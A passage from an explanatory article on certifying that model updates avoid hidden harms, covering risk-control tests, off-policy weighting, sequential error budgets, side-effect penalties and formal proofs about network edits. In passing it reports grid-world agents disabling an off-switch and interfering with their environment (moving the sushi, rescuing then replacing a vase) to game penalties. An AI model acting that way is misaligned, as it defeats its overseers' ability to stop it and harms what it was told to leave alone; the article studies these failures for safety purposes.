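and the setting passes only if the data reject this hypothesis. As the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, such control of risk doesn't depend on how good the original model is or on what distribution the data follow.

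A p-value measures the evidence against each hypothesis. It is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the true loss were exactly equal to the budget. The earlier invented test showed a drop of 1 point with a standard error of 0.58, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003 for a 3-point budget and 0.5 for a 1-point budget.

Testing 20 coefficients at a 5% error rate each can raise the chance that at least one over-budget coefficient passes by luck well above 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of coefficients, so each must pass at 0.25%. Then, with probability at least 95%, every coefficient that passes is within the budget. The operator can compare all the results and choose the passing coefficient that reduces sycophancy most, without further correction.

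Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the error rate. Before looking at the holdout, the operator orders the coefficients, for example from the weakest steering to the strongest. They then test each in turn at the full 5% level and stop at the first failure. They can accept a coefficient that truly breaks the budget only if the first such coefficient in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%.

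With a standard error of 0.58 points and a 3-point budget, a coefficient passes in a fixed sequence if its observed loss is below about 2.0 points. Under the Bonferroni correction for 20 settings, the loss must be below about 1.4 points. In a fixed sequence, however, one unlucky failure early on blocks every stronger coefficient, even if some of them would have passed.

Neither procedure needs an extra correction for using three benchmarks if a coefficient must pass on all three. A coefficient that truly exceeds the budget on HellaSwag, for example, can be accepted only if it passes the HellaSwag test, which happens with probability at most δ. However, requiring all three passes makes rejecting a harmless coefficient more likely, because it can fail any one of the tests.

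*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) applied the method to reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. Stopping the reasoning early saves money but sometimes loses a correct answer that full reasoning would have reached. Dong and colleagues certified a limit of 5% on the share of questions lost this way. These losses are the negative flips described earlier, and the certificate also limits the drop in average accuracy, which can't exceed their share. On free-form mathematics with Qwen3 models, a learned stopping rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more tokens than a fixed cut-off, and accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below full reasoning.

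Certification depends heavily on the test questions resembling the live ones. When Dong and colleagues applied policies certified on one benchmark to another, losses exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairs. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought every pair back under the limit. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) found a similar problem with a rule for when a model should withhold its answer. On new datasets where the model's error rate was already above the limit, a rule calibrated elsewhere exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers.

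*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the same logic to best-of-N sampling, in which a model drafts N answers and a scoring system picks one. The method computes lower bounds on the improvement for all values of N at once, and keeps N = 1, the unchanged model, if no bound is above zero. Its "no-harm guarantee" is asymptotic, meaning it holds exactly only as the sample grows without limit.

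### How many questions the test needs

The strictest of the common bounds uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each observation lies within a known range. The paired difference D is always between −1 and 1, so

L = D̄ − √(2·ln(1/δ)/n)

If the observed change is zero, the candidate passes when the number of questions, n, is at least 2·ln(1/δ)/ε². With δ = 5% and a budget ε of 1 percentage point, that is about 59,900 questions.

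Hoeffding's bound is so demanding because it allows for the possibility that every answer flips. A lightly steered model may change only 5% of its answers from right to wrong or back. The variance of D is then 0.05 instead of the worst-case 1, and the normal approximation from the earlier example needs only about 1,350 questions. So with 1,500 questions, a candidate with no observed loss just passes at 1 point. The empirical Bernstein bound is a compromise, since it uses the observed variance but does not assume that the average follows a normal curve. For an observed change of zero, the three methods need roughly these numbers of questions:

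| Loss budget | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein, 5% of answers flip | Normal approximation, 5% of answers flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 6,700 | 1,300 | 150 |
| 1 point | 59,900 | 6,700 | 1,350 |
| 0.1 points | 5,990,000 | 403,000 | 135,000 |

The 150 in the top row is unreliable because 5% of 150 questions is only seven or eight flips, too few for a normal approximation. An operator with so little data should use an exact test.

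The choice of bound also affects how many cases can be certified in practice. Kotte compared bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, scoring method and risk limit. At strict limits, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of them, the empirical Bernstein bound certified 72, and a bound that works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis certified 80.

The figures in the table assume an observed change of exactly zero, but a candidate that is truly as accurate as the incumbent will show a negative change about half the time. With 1,500 questions, a 1-point budget and a 5% flip rate, such a candidate passes only about 53% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the operator needs about 3,100 questions. Clustering increases the number further, by a factor of nine if it triples the standard error, as in Miller's example.

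Testing for rare harms requires a large sample, even when the candidate never makes a mistake. If the operator will tolerate a certain kind of dangerous answer in at most one conversation in 10,000, the test needs about 30,000 independent conversations with no such answer.

### Learning from the incumbent's conversations

Recorded conversations show users' reactions only to the incumbent, a problem that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh dealt with through importance weights. If the incumbent had a 20% chance of giving a certain answer and the candidate would have a 60% chance, then what happened after that answer counts three times. For a whole record, the weight is a product over all the choices the model made:

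w = ∏ₜ π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π₀ is the incumbent, π_θ is the candidate, and aₜ is the action chosen in situation sₜ. In a language model, each action is one token (a word or part of a word) and the situation is the conversation so far. The probabilities of the user's words cancel out of w, because a user who sees the same conversation reacts the same way whichever model wrote it. The average of w times the outcome is then an unbiased estimate of how the candidate would have performed.

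The operator can calculate these weights for a steered model by running the recorded text through the model twice, once with the steering vector and once without, and reading off the probability of each token. The incumbent must have chosen its words with some randomness, though, because the records contain no information about answers it never gives.

The weights become less reliable as the text gets longer. In an invented example, steering typically changes each token's probability by about 10%, up or down, independently for each token. Over 500 tokens, the logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so weights nine times too large or too small are common. If the logarithm follows a normal curve, 10,000 recorded answers are about as informative as 67 answers from the candidate itself. At 1,000 tokens, they are less informative than one.

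Most of the weights are then tiny and a few are huge. According to *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018), this makes confidence bounds on such data hard to estimate. Thomas and colleagues tried three bounds. The first uses a concentration inequality and makes no false assumptions, but it is very cautious. The second uses the t-test, which assumes the average is normally distributed. The third is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data 2,000 times. On Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill, the first bound produced safe improvements from 900 recorded runs. The bootstrap needed as few as 50, although its error rate can exceed δ.

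The algorithm wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, and never in a small grid maze or in a marketing task based on a large company's data. The permitted error rate was 5%, so the tests were more cautious than they had to be. All three tasks are far simpler than conversation, where the weights would vary much more.

### Copying the incumbent where data are thin

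Laroche, Trichelair and des Combes, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), avoid importance weights, which they criticise for having high variance and failing over long sequences. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in the records for each situation. If an action appears fewer than N∧ times in a situation, the new policy must give it the same probability there as the baseline does.

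*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) restates the guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is at most a small amount ζ worse than the baseline. It also describes a variant that restricts the search less and found better policies in tests, but has a looser proven bound.

SPIBB is hard to apply to a chat model. Two conversations rarely match word for word beyond the first sentence, so nearly every count would be below N∧ and the method would copy the incumbent almost everywhere. The operator could group conversations into broad types, such as "asks about a symptom", and answers into a few kinds, such as "reassures" and "refers to a doctor". But the guarantee would then depend on treating all conversations of one type as interchangeable, even when one is about a mild rash and another is about chest pain.

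### Capping how far the candidate can depart

A more recent method limits the weights themselves. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, combine a safe policy π₀ with an optimised but untested one, π_θ, by capping the ratio between them at a number β:

π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π_θ(a | x), β·π₀(a | x))

Suppose the incumbent reassures a worried user 1% of the time and refers them to a doctor 99% of the time, while the candidate reassures 20% of the time. The ratio for reassurance is 20. With β = 5, the cap cuts 20% to 5%, and after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the combined policy reassures about 5.9% of the time. The combined policy matches the incumbent when β is very small and the candidate when β is very large.

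To use the combined policy, the operator has the candidate draft an answer, then divides the draft's probability under the candidate by its probability under the other model. If this ratio is at most β, the user gets the draft. If it is higher, the system keeps the draft with probability β divided by the ratio, and otherwise starts again. The method requires no retraining, but each rejected draft uses computing time.

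The researchers choose β from data that the safe policy has already produced. They start with a small β and raise it step by step, reweighting the recorded harms at each step to estimate how much harm the combined policy would cause. The estimate also includes a pessimistic entry for the next, unseen case, as if it were certain to turn out as badly as possible. They stop before the estimate exceeds the user's limit α. The theorem then gives

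E[harm] ≤ α + max(α, B − α)·s

where B is the largest possible harm in one case and s measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one record were different. With α = 5%, B = 1 and s = 0.02, average harm is at most 6.9%.

This guarantee is weaker than that of Learn then Test. It limits harm on average over many repetitions of the whole process, so a single calibration can produce a policy whose harm is well above the limit. Learn then Test keeps the probability of such a result below δ. The weaker guarantee leaves more room for useful behaviour. In a related experiment on filtering false claims out of medical answers, Prinster and colleagues' method for controlling average harm kept more of the true claims than Learn then Test did.

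The theorem assumes that the safe policy's own harm is at most α and that users keep asking the same mix of questions. It also requires exact weights, which take too much computation to calculate, so the experiments used approximations that the proof doesn't cover.

In the experiment closest to a chat model, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in an artificial version of protein design, where some sequences are infeasible. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. With it, the infeasible share stayed near the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because the search wasted fewer trials. A chat operator could not accept harm rates near 60%. The sequences were also only 32 tokens long, and the ratios would spread much more widely over answers of several hundred tokens. A strict cap would then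 reject most of the candidate's drafts, and a loose one would leave estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted records.

### One update after another

If the tests are independent and each has a 5% error rate, testing 20 bad updates in a row carries a 64% risk of accepting at least one, the same as testing 20 bad candidates at once. Without independence, the only general bound on this risk is the sum of the error rates, which here is 100% and therefore no guarantee. Thomas and colleagues originally gave a bound of 2δ for any number of rounds, where δ is the error rate of each test. Thomas (2017) corrected it to kδ for k rounds in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*.

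Permitted losses also add up, as in biocreep. If each update may lose up to 1 point, 20 updates can lose 20 points in total, even if every test result is correct. A smaller δ doesn't prevent this, because none of these acceptances is an error.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, address both problems. A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and set one error budget for the entire sequence of updates. One of their schedules gives attempt k the error rate

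αₖ = δ / (k·(k + 1))

With δ = 5%, the first attempt is allowed a 2.5% chance of accepting a bad change, the second 0.83%, the tenth 0.045% and the twentieth 0.012%. These rates never add up to more than 5% over any number of attempts, so the probability of ever accepting a bad change is at most 5%. Failed attempts use up their share too, because a bad candidate could have passed. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that came before it.

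To stop losses from adding up, Wu and colleagues set the allowed loss to zero and accept only strict improvements. With probability at least 95%, the score they certify then never falls. This guarantee covers only that score, so an update that raises it could still lower HellaSwag accuracy. For the protected measures, the operator still needs the comparison with a fixed older model, which limits the total loss across all updates to 1 point. This comparison needs more questions as the models drift apart. If 20% of answers differ in correctness from the old model's instead of 5%, it needs four times as many.

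Later tests also need more questions because their allowed error rates are smaller. Under Hoeffding's bound, the twentieth attempt needs about three times as many questions as a single test with a 5% error rate. If the operator knows in advance that there will be exactly 20 attempts, each can be given a 0.25% error rate and needs only twice as many questions as the single test.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on an image classifier, using ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. After initial training, they made three copies of the model and trained each further at a different learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. They chose the best copy as the candidate using one set of images, then compared it with the original model on 25,000 random draws from another set. The candidate was right on 3,941 draws where the original was wrong, and wrong on 954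 where the original was right. Its accuracy was 11.9 percentage points higher, and it replaced the original model.

In the second round, the best of three further copies scored 0.43 points higher than the current model on the first set of images. On the 25,000 test draws, it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the procedure kept the current model. In a final check on 12,804 separate images, the original model was 65.4% accurate and the accepted model was 77.4% accurate. The rejected candidate scored only 0.04 points higher than the accepted model. The two tests took about 30 seconds each, compared with roughly four hours for training.

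The run shows that the procedure can accept a large improvement and reject a doubtful one. But an ordinary 5% test would have made the same two decisions, and two attempts are too few to show whether the error budget works over a long sequence. The revised paper treats a longer history of 40 proposals as exploratory because the records of those proposals don't show that the tests behind the acceptances were valid.

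The paper's simulations show the budget's drawback more clearly. Each simulated sequence had 40 rounds with a mixture of helpful, useless and harmful proposals. When each round used a separate 5% test, between 3.4% and 4.0% of sequences included at least one wrong acceptance. This was far below the worst case of 64% because most proposals either weren't bad or had less than a 5% chance of passing. The overall budget reduced the rate to 0.2% or less, but almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that did nothing. In simulations where even the larger improvements were modest, the budget also reduced the number of helpful changes accepted per sequence from about 1.3 to 0.3.

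An operator whose candidates are mostly harmless may therefore lose more from missed improvements than from an occasional useless update. A stricter test is needed when candidates are often harmful. In a numerical task from the same paper, a quick check on eight examples, with no proper test, accepted a harmful change in 76.5% of sequences. Separate 5% tests and the overall budget both reduced the observed rate to zero, but the separate tests needed less data.

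A fixed budget can also stop progress. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence available in each attempt is limited in a certain way, only a finite number of changes will ever be accepted. Collecting more data per attempt can postpone that point, or avoid it if the amount keeps growing. Resetting the budget every year would also let updates continue, but the 5% would then apply to each year separately rather than to the model's whole history.

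## Theory: what can be said about effects nobody measured

A lower confidence bound on HellaSwag accuracy limits only the loss on HellaSwag. Suppose two candidates, A and B, answer every benchmark question identically and show equally little sycophancy on the test prompts. They differ only when a user describes a rash. A refers more of the people who need a doctor than the incumbent does, and B refers fewer.

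The operator's tests produce the same data for both, so any procedure that uses only those data accepts them equally often:

P(accept A) = P(accept B)

If the operator may accept B with probability at most δ, the same limit applies to A, because A and B produce the same measurements. A procedure that guarded against every conceivable hidden loss would therefore reject nearly every candidate, including helpful ones. Adding benchmark questions doesn't help if A and B answer those identically too. The hidden difference could even be in the benchmark answers, if the operator scores only the chosen letter and ignores the explanation.

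Åslund and Lomuscio (2024) state in *Pilot Experimentation for Safe Exploration and Side-Effects Avoidance* that a learning agent cannot avoid side effects without some prior knowledge. Any guarantee about an unmeasured side effect therefore needs an assumption that links that effect to something the operator measures.

### Assuming that the answers barely change

B is dangerous because its answers about rashes differ from the incumbent's. If a candidate's answers are nearly the same as the incumbent's, it can't do much harm, whatever the subject. The total variation distance makes "nearly the same" precise. Let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities that the incumbent and the candidate give answer y to a prompt:

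TV = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

It is 0 if the two models behave identically and 1 if they never give the same answer. Now take any effect f that scores each answer between 0 and 1, such as whether the answer recommends a doctor. Its average satisfies

|E_Q[f] − E_P[f]| ≤ TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Replacing the incumbent removes probability from some answers and adds the same amount, TV, to others. In the worst case, every answer that loses probability scores 1 and every answer that gains it scores 0, so the average falls by TV. The second step is Pinsker's inequality, where KL is the KL divergence, the average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over the incumbent's answers. The limit holds even if nobody has defined f or thought of it.

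A KL divergence of 0.02 per response limits the change in any such effect to 10 percentage points. The divergence adds up over tokens, so 0.001 per token over a 200-token answer gives 0.2, which raises the limit to 32 points. To guarantee that the loss stays within a budget of 3 points, the operator would need a divergence of at most 0.0018 per response, or nine millionths per token. In the earlier invented example, where steering changed each token's probability by about 10%, the divergence per token is more than 500 times that maximum.

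The operator can often get a tighter limit by estimating TV directly. If w is the importance weight of a recorded answer (its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the incumbent), then

TV = E_P[max(0, 1 − w)]

Each answer contributes a number between 0 and 1 to this average, even when the answers are long and their weights vary widely. With 10,000 recorded answers to independent prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the average distance that is about 0.012 above the estimate. When the divergence is 0.2 and the logarithms of the weights follow a normal curve, the true distance is about 0.25, while Pinsker's bound is 0.32.

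The limit also covers what users do after reading an answer, including slow harms that a short trial would miss, because users react only to the text. But divergence adds up over conversations. If someone has 100 conversations with a divergence of 0.02 each, the total is 2 and Pinsker's limit is 1, so the inequality no longer rules anything out.

The intended effect is also a change in a score between 0 and 1, so the distance must be at least as large as that effect. If steering makes sycophantic answers 20 percentage points less common, the distance is at least 0.2, and this method can never limit hidden effects on the same prompts to less than 20 points. The operator could steer only when a prompt invites flattery. If 5% of prompts do, the other 95% get exactly the same answers as before, but the same problem remains for the 5%.

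The limit is also an average over the sampled prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 comes from someone who has taken too many tablets, and the candidate gets all of these wrong where the incumbent got them right. This adds only 0.001 to the average distance. To limit the change in that group to 3 points, the operator would have to keep the overall average below 0.00003. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar note in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that a side effect can be rare across all uses and still frequent in a small subset of cases. The operator can measure the distance separately for any group they think of and can sample, but has only the average for the others.

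All of these figures are ceilings. How much behaviour actually shifts at a given divergence is a question for measurement.

### Assuming that hidden bias is limited

Sometimes the operator has outcomes for the candidate, but not from a fair comparison. Suppose the less sycophantic version is an optional setting, and users who switch it on are more satisfied than those who don't. The users who switch it on may be people who like blunt answers. Statisticians call it confounding when something unrecorded affects both who gets the new version and how well they do with it.

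Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, describe an observational study in the Women's Health Initiative that linked hormone replacement therapy to 40 to 50% less coronary heart disease. In the parallel randomised trial, heart disease became so much more common among treated women that the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. A common explanation is that women who chose the therapy in the observational study also tended to exercise and eat well.

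Kallus and Zhou assume that hidden factors can change a person's odds of getting the treatment by at most a factor Γ. Let ẽ be the probability of treatment given everything in the records, and e the true probability, which also depends on what the records leave out:

1/Γ ≤ [e/(1 − e)] / [ẽ/(1 − ẽ)] ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means there is no hidden bias, and as Γ grows without limit, any amount is possible. If half of all similar users switch the setting on, Γ = 1.5 means each user's true probability of doing so is between 40% and 60%.

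Each recorded outcome then gets the weight 1/e. Because e is unknown, the method scores each new policy using the permitted values of e that make it look worst against the baseline, and searches for the policy with the best worst-case score. The baseline's loss against itself is always zero, so the method can return the baseline if no other policy has a better worst case.

In an invented example, 84% of users with the new setting and 80% of users without it are satisfied. With Γ = 1.5, satisfied users may be over-represented in the first group and under-represented in the second. Correcting for the worst case gives 77.8% with the new setting and 85.7% without it, so the apparent gain of 4 points could be a loss of about 8. Even ignoring sampling error, the new setting still comes out ahead in the worst case only if Γ is below about 1.15, which means that no hidden factor moves a user's probability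 of getting the new setting outside roughly 47 to 53%.

Kallus and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true loss relative to the baseline is at most the worst-case estimate plus an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. The proof requires Γ to be large enough, outcomes to lie in a known range, everyone to have had some minimum chance of each treatment, and the policy's complexity to be limited.

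They tested the method by learning policies from the observational data on 48,458 women and evaluating them on 13,594 women in the randomised trial. They added an artificial benefit to the blood-pressure results of treated women so that the therapy would help some women. When this benefit was moderate, standard methods produced policies worse than treating nobody, while the robust method found an improvement at some values of Γ. When the benefit was so large that nearly everyone should have had the therapy, the robust method did worse than a standard one because it treated too few women.

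Γ cannot be estimated from the records. Kallus and Zhou suggest ignoring each recorded variable in turn and seeing how much the apparent odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, ignoring most variables other than age changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Someone who believes that no hidden factor is stronger than these variables can set Γ accordingly, but the records cannot confirm that belief.

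Later work has the same aim but improves the estimates. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), Hess, Frauen and colleagues argue that the original calculation is unstable and gives wider bounds than necessary, and they derive a direct formula for the worst case. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also maximises the worst-case gain over a given baseline.

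This approach protects the operator against hidden causes but not hidden outcomes. Somebody still has to measure satisfaction, and the result implies nothing about rashes. An operator who randomly assigns users to the candidate also needs this protection much less, because random assignment removes the hidden link between the kind of user and the version they get.

### Assuming that a proxy carries the whole effect

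If the operator cannot measure an outcome, they may measure something that usually goes with it. Suppose the outcome that matters is whether users with a worrying symptom see a doctor, which happens outside the chat. The operator can record only whether the answer recommended it. With the incumbent, 60% of users who get this advice see a doctor, compared with 20% of those who don't get it. The incumbent gives the advice half the time and the candidate 70% of the time. If users respond as before, the share who see a doctor would rise from 40% to 48%.

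With S for the proxy and Y for the outcome, that prediction requires

E[Y | S, candidate] = E[Y | S, incumbent]

In words, once we know whether the answer recommended a doctor, it makes no difference which model wrote it. A strong correlation under the incumbent doesn't establish this. If the candidate recommends a doctor for trivial rashes too, users may start to ignore the advice. If the share who follow it falls from 60% to 45%, the overall share who go to a doctor drops to 37.5%, even though the proxy improved.

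The incumbent's records can't show whether this will happen, but past updates offer some evidence. If the proxy correctly predicted the outcome of ten earlier changes, that is some reason to trust it for an eleventh of the same kind. Those successes are weaker evidence for a new type of intervention, or for one the operator tuned to score well on the proxy, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up ratings.

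*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes an experiment in which a proxy worked and then stopped working. The researchers trained agents (programs that choose actions to earn reward) in SafeLife, a game on a grid of living and dead cells. They counted damage to green cells as the side effect but left green cells out of the agents' reward. One agent also lost points for every cell, of any colour, that differed from its starting state.

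In three versions of the game, cells changed little unless the agent interfered, so total change was a good proxy for damage to green cells. The agent penalized for total change did little damage, and in two of these versions it did less than an agent with a more elaborate penalty. In the fourth version, new yellow cells kept appearing at random, so the agent was penalized for many changes it had not caused. It wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

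### Penalising change as such

The SafeLife penalty is a crude member of a family of methods that discourage change in general, in the hope of preventing the harmful kind. At each step the agent receives

r − β·d

where r is the reward for its task, d is the distance between the current state of the world and some baseline state, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Designers have to choose both the baseline and the measure of distance.

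The obvious baseline is the status quo, the state in which the agent started. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows how this baseline can fail, using a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with two of the three penalties tested took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, although this had nothing to do with their task.

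An inaction baseline instead compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized when that happens and has no reason to interfere. But in another test, a vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Many of the agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back.

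A stepwise version avoids both problems by comparing the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that one step. It needs an extra calculation to catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt.

Operators also have to choose a baseline in live trials. If satisfaction falls from 80% to 77% in the month after a release, a comparison with the previous month attributes the whole drop to the new model, though users may have been getting harder to please anyway. Keeping some users on the incumbent during the same month supplies the inaction baseline. But this baseline can hide harm when inaction is itself harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Similarly, if the incumbent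 is already harming users, a candidate that does no worse can still be harmful.

As their measure of distance, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability:

d = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′; s) − R(s_now; s), 0)

R(x; s) is 1 if the agent is in state s and usually falls towards 0 as s becomes harder to reach from x. The current state is s_now, the baseline state is s′, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states, so d is the average loss of options. Pushing a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, removes more options than pushing it sideways, and agents with this penalty avoided the corner. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could restore the baseline state, was at its maximum for both moves. Agents with that penalty took the shorter route, which pushed the box into the corner.

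Attainable utility preservation replaces the states an agent can reach with the goals it can achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the premise that designers have left something out of the agent's goal and don't know what. They substitute a set of auxiliary goals, which they generate at random:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could still do on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. A broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers forgot. So an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals should tend to preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

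In small grid worlds, as few as five random goals were enough. The full method achieved the best outcome in all five tests, which included not bumping into a person and not disabling an off-switch. Relative reachability did so in three. The researchers attributed its other two results to its baseline and to the fact that it penalises only losses of ability. Disabling its off-switch increases an agent's ability, so a penalty on losses doesn't discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains as well also discourages useful changes.

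The 2020 SafeLife experiments tested the idea in a world with billions of states, using a single auxiliary goal that a neural network had derived from random exploration. Across the four tasks, side effects fell to 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of the level caused by an agent with no penalty. In the task with the yellow cells, the agent also earned 11% more reward. Using four or eight auxiliary goals did not bring the improvement the researchers had expected from their earlier work. A large enough penalty made the agent stop moving.

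None of this is a guarantee. The method relies on a correlation between the agent's ability to achieve one goal and its ability to achieve others, which the experiments support only for these games. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the penalty depends only on the agent's own abilities, so the agent may not be penalized for an action that hurts somebody else but doesn't limit what it can do itself.

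An operator could borrow the idea by scoring candidates on many arbitrary behaviours, as Ong and colleagues did, and limiting the total change. This would detect broad damage, but probably not a narrow change. Breaking a machine obstructs many goals at once, whereas a model could become curt with grieving users while its coding and arithmetic stay the same.

### Relying on people to notice

Doctors guard against side effects that nobody predicted by giving a new drug to a few volunteers, waiting, and enlarging the trial if nothing bad happens. Åslund and Lomuscio turn this practice into an algorithm. They divide the world into separate "cells", such as individual users of a recommendation system, and add "regulators", who can report a cell as safe or unsafe or stay silent. A rule might require that, with high probability, no more than three users suffer a side effect within a set waiting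 period. The algorithm starts from a policy known to be safe and allows a change only if it can show that the change satisfies the rule.

Åslund and Lomuscio prove that the algorithm obeys such rules with high probability while it learns. Nobody has to list the possible harms in advance, as long as a regulator recognises one when they see it. But the proof assumes that what happens to one user doesn't affect another, and that regulators never contradict each other.

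For a chat model, the regulators might be clinicians who read samples of medical conversations, or users who complain. Clinicians could catch candidate B. Complaints are a poor safeguard against sycophancy because a flattered user may not notice anything wrong. The algorithm does not count a regulator's silence as evidence of safety, and an operator should not count a lack of complaints as evidence of safety either.

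### Rare harms

Small pilots limit how many people a bad candidate can hurt, but they provide little evidence about rare harms. If a harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the probability that n independent conversations contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a harm doesn't appear in 1,000 conversations, it could still affect 0.3% of conversations overall. To rule out a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, the operator needs about three million conversations without it. If 500 million weekly users have one conversation each, a harm that rare would still reach 500 people a week.

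Three million conversations is a best case. If reviewers miss half of the harmful ones, the operator needs six million. A single harmful conversation in the sample raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. No finite number of clean conversations brings the bound to zero, and there is a theorem that finite testing cannot certify that a behaviour has been removed.

The same rule applies to behaviours if the operator picks them at random. Suppose they draw 60 from a long list, measure each accurately, and find none that got worse by more than the budget. Then, with 95% confidence, no more than about 5% of the listed behaviours got worse by that much. On a list of 2,000, that could still be about 100 behaviours, and behaviours missing from the list could have changed by any amount.

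Prior knowledge can reduce the number of conversations an operator needs to check. Suppose a harm can arise only when users ask about overdoses, and one conversation in 1,000 is about overdoses. The operator can then sample from those alone. If 3,000 of them show no harm, the rate is below one in 1,000 within the group, and so below one in a million overall. This takes a thousandth as many conversations as sampling from all traffic, but the overall bound holds only if the harm doesn't occur in other conversations.

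## Formal proofs that cover a whole region of inputs or weights

An operator can collect any number of harmless conversations, and the next one could still go wrong. A formal proof can rule out a harm for every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody has tried. For example, if a network outputs 2x − 1 and any output above zero counts as harm, testing x = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 shows only that those three inputs are harmless. Algebra shows that the output is at most −0.2 for every x between 0 and 0.4.

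A real network has far more terms, but anyone who has its weights can in principle apply the same reasoning. The proof requires an exact mathematical definition of harm, which a human tester doesn't need.

### Proving that an edit removes one skill and keeps another

In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) prove such statements about edited networks. Their simplest network has one hidden layer. Each neuron in it adds up its weighted inputs and applies the ReLU, written ρ below, which keeps the sum if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. The network has one output for skill A and one for skill B, and a skill is active when its output is above zero.

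Let R be a region of inputs where skill A is active before the edit, and let g be the edited network. Removal means

g_A(x) ≤ 0 for every x in R

Proving that skill B is preserved requires two such claims. B's output must stay above zero throughout the region where the skill should be active, and at or below zero throughout the region where it shouldn't be.

The certified radius is how far the region can grow on every side before the claim fails. In one toy network, skill B should be active whenever the second input is above 0.5. The claim covered values from 0.6 upwards and had a certified radius of 0.0961, so the proof held down to 0.5039, close to the true threshold.

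To prove a claim, Uddin and colleagues use a program called Z3 to search the region for an input that violates it. Each ReLU creates two cases (its sum is positive or not), and within any combination of cases the output is a linear function that Z3 can handle exactly. Z3 either returns a violating input or proves that none exists, which means the claim holds at every point of the region. Repeating the search on larger and smaller regions narrows down the radius. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so Uddin and colleagues proved many of the claims with a margin larger than the rounding error.

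The number of combinations can double with each added neuron, which limits the method to tiny models. Uddin and colleagues built a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with activations only 8 numbers wide. For inputs of six tokens, one proof took 230 seconds. At a width of 12, Z3 did not finish within the 300-second limit. By comparison, Qwen2-1.5B, a small chat model, has activations 1,536 numbers wide.

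Standard transformers also use exponentials and divisions, which Z3's linear arithmetic can't express. For these, Uddin and colleagues used bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on the result of each step and carries them through the network. If the upper bound on skill A is at or below zero, the edit has removed the skill throughout the region. If it is above zero, the result is inconclusive, because the bound may be loose.

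They used this method to certify an edit to a two-layer transformer. The removal radius was at least 0.0091, and a direct search first found violations at 0.03, so the true radius lies between the two. These distances measure changes to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Replacing one token with another moves the embedding by at least 2.94, more than 300 times the certified radius, so a certificate around one prompt doesn't cover the same prompt with one word changed. The exact proofs for the simplified transformer are stronger in this respect because they cover every possible sequence of tokens.

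### How a skill can survive every test

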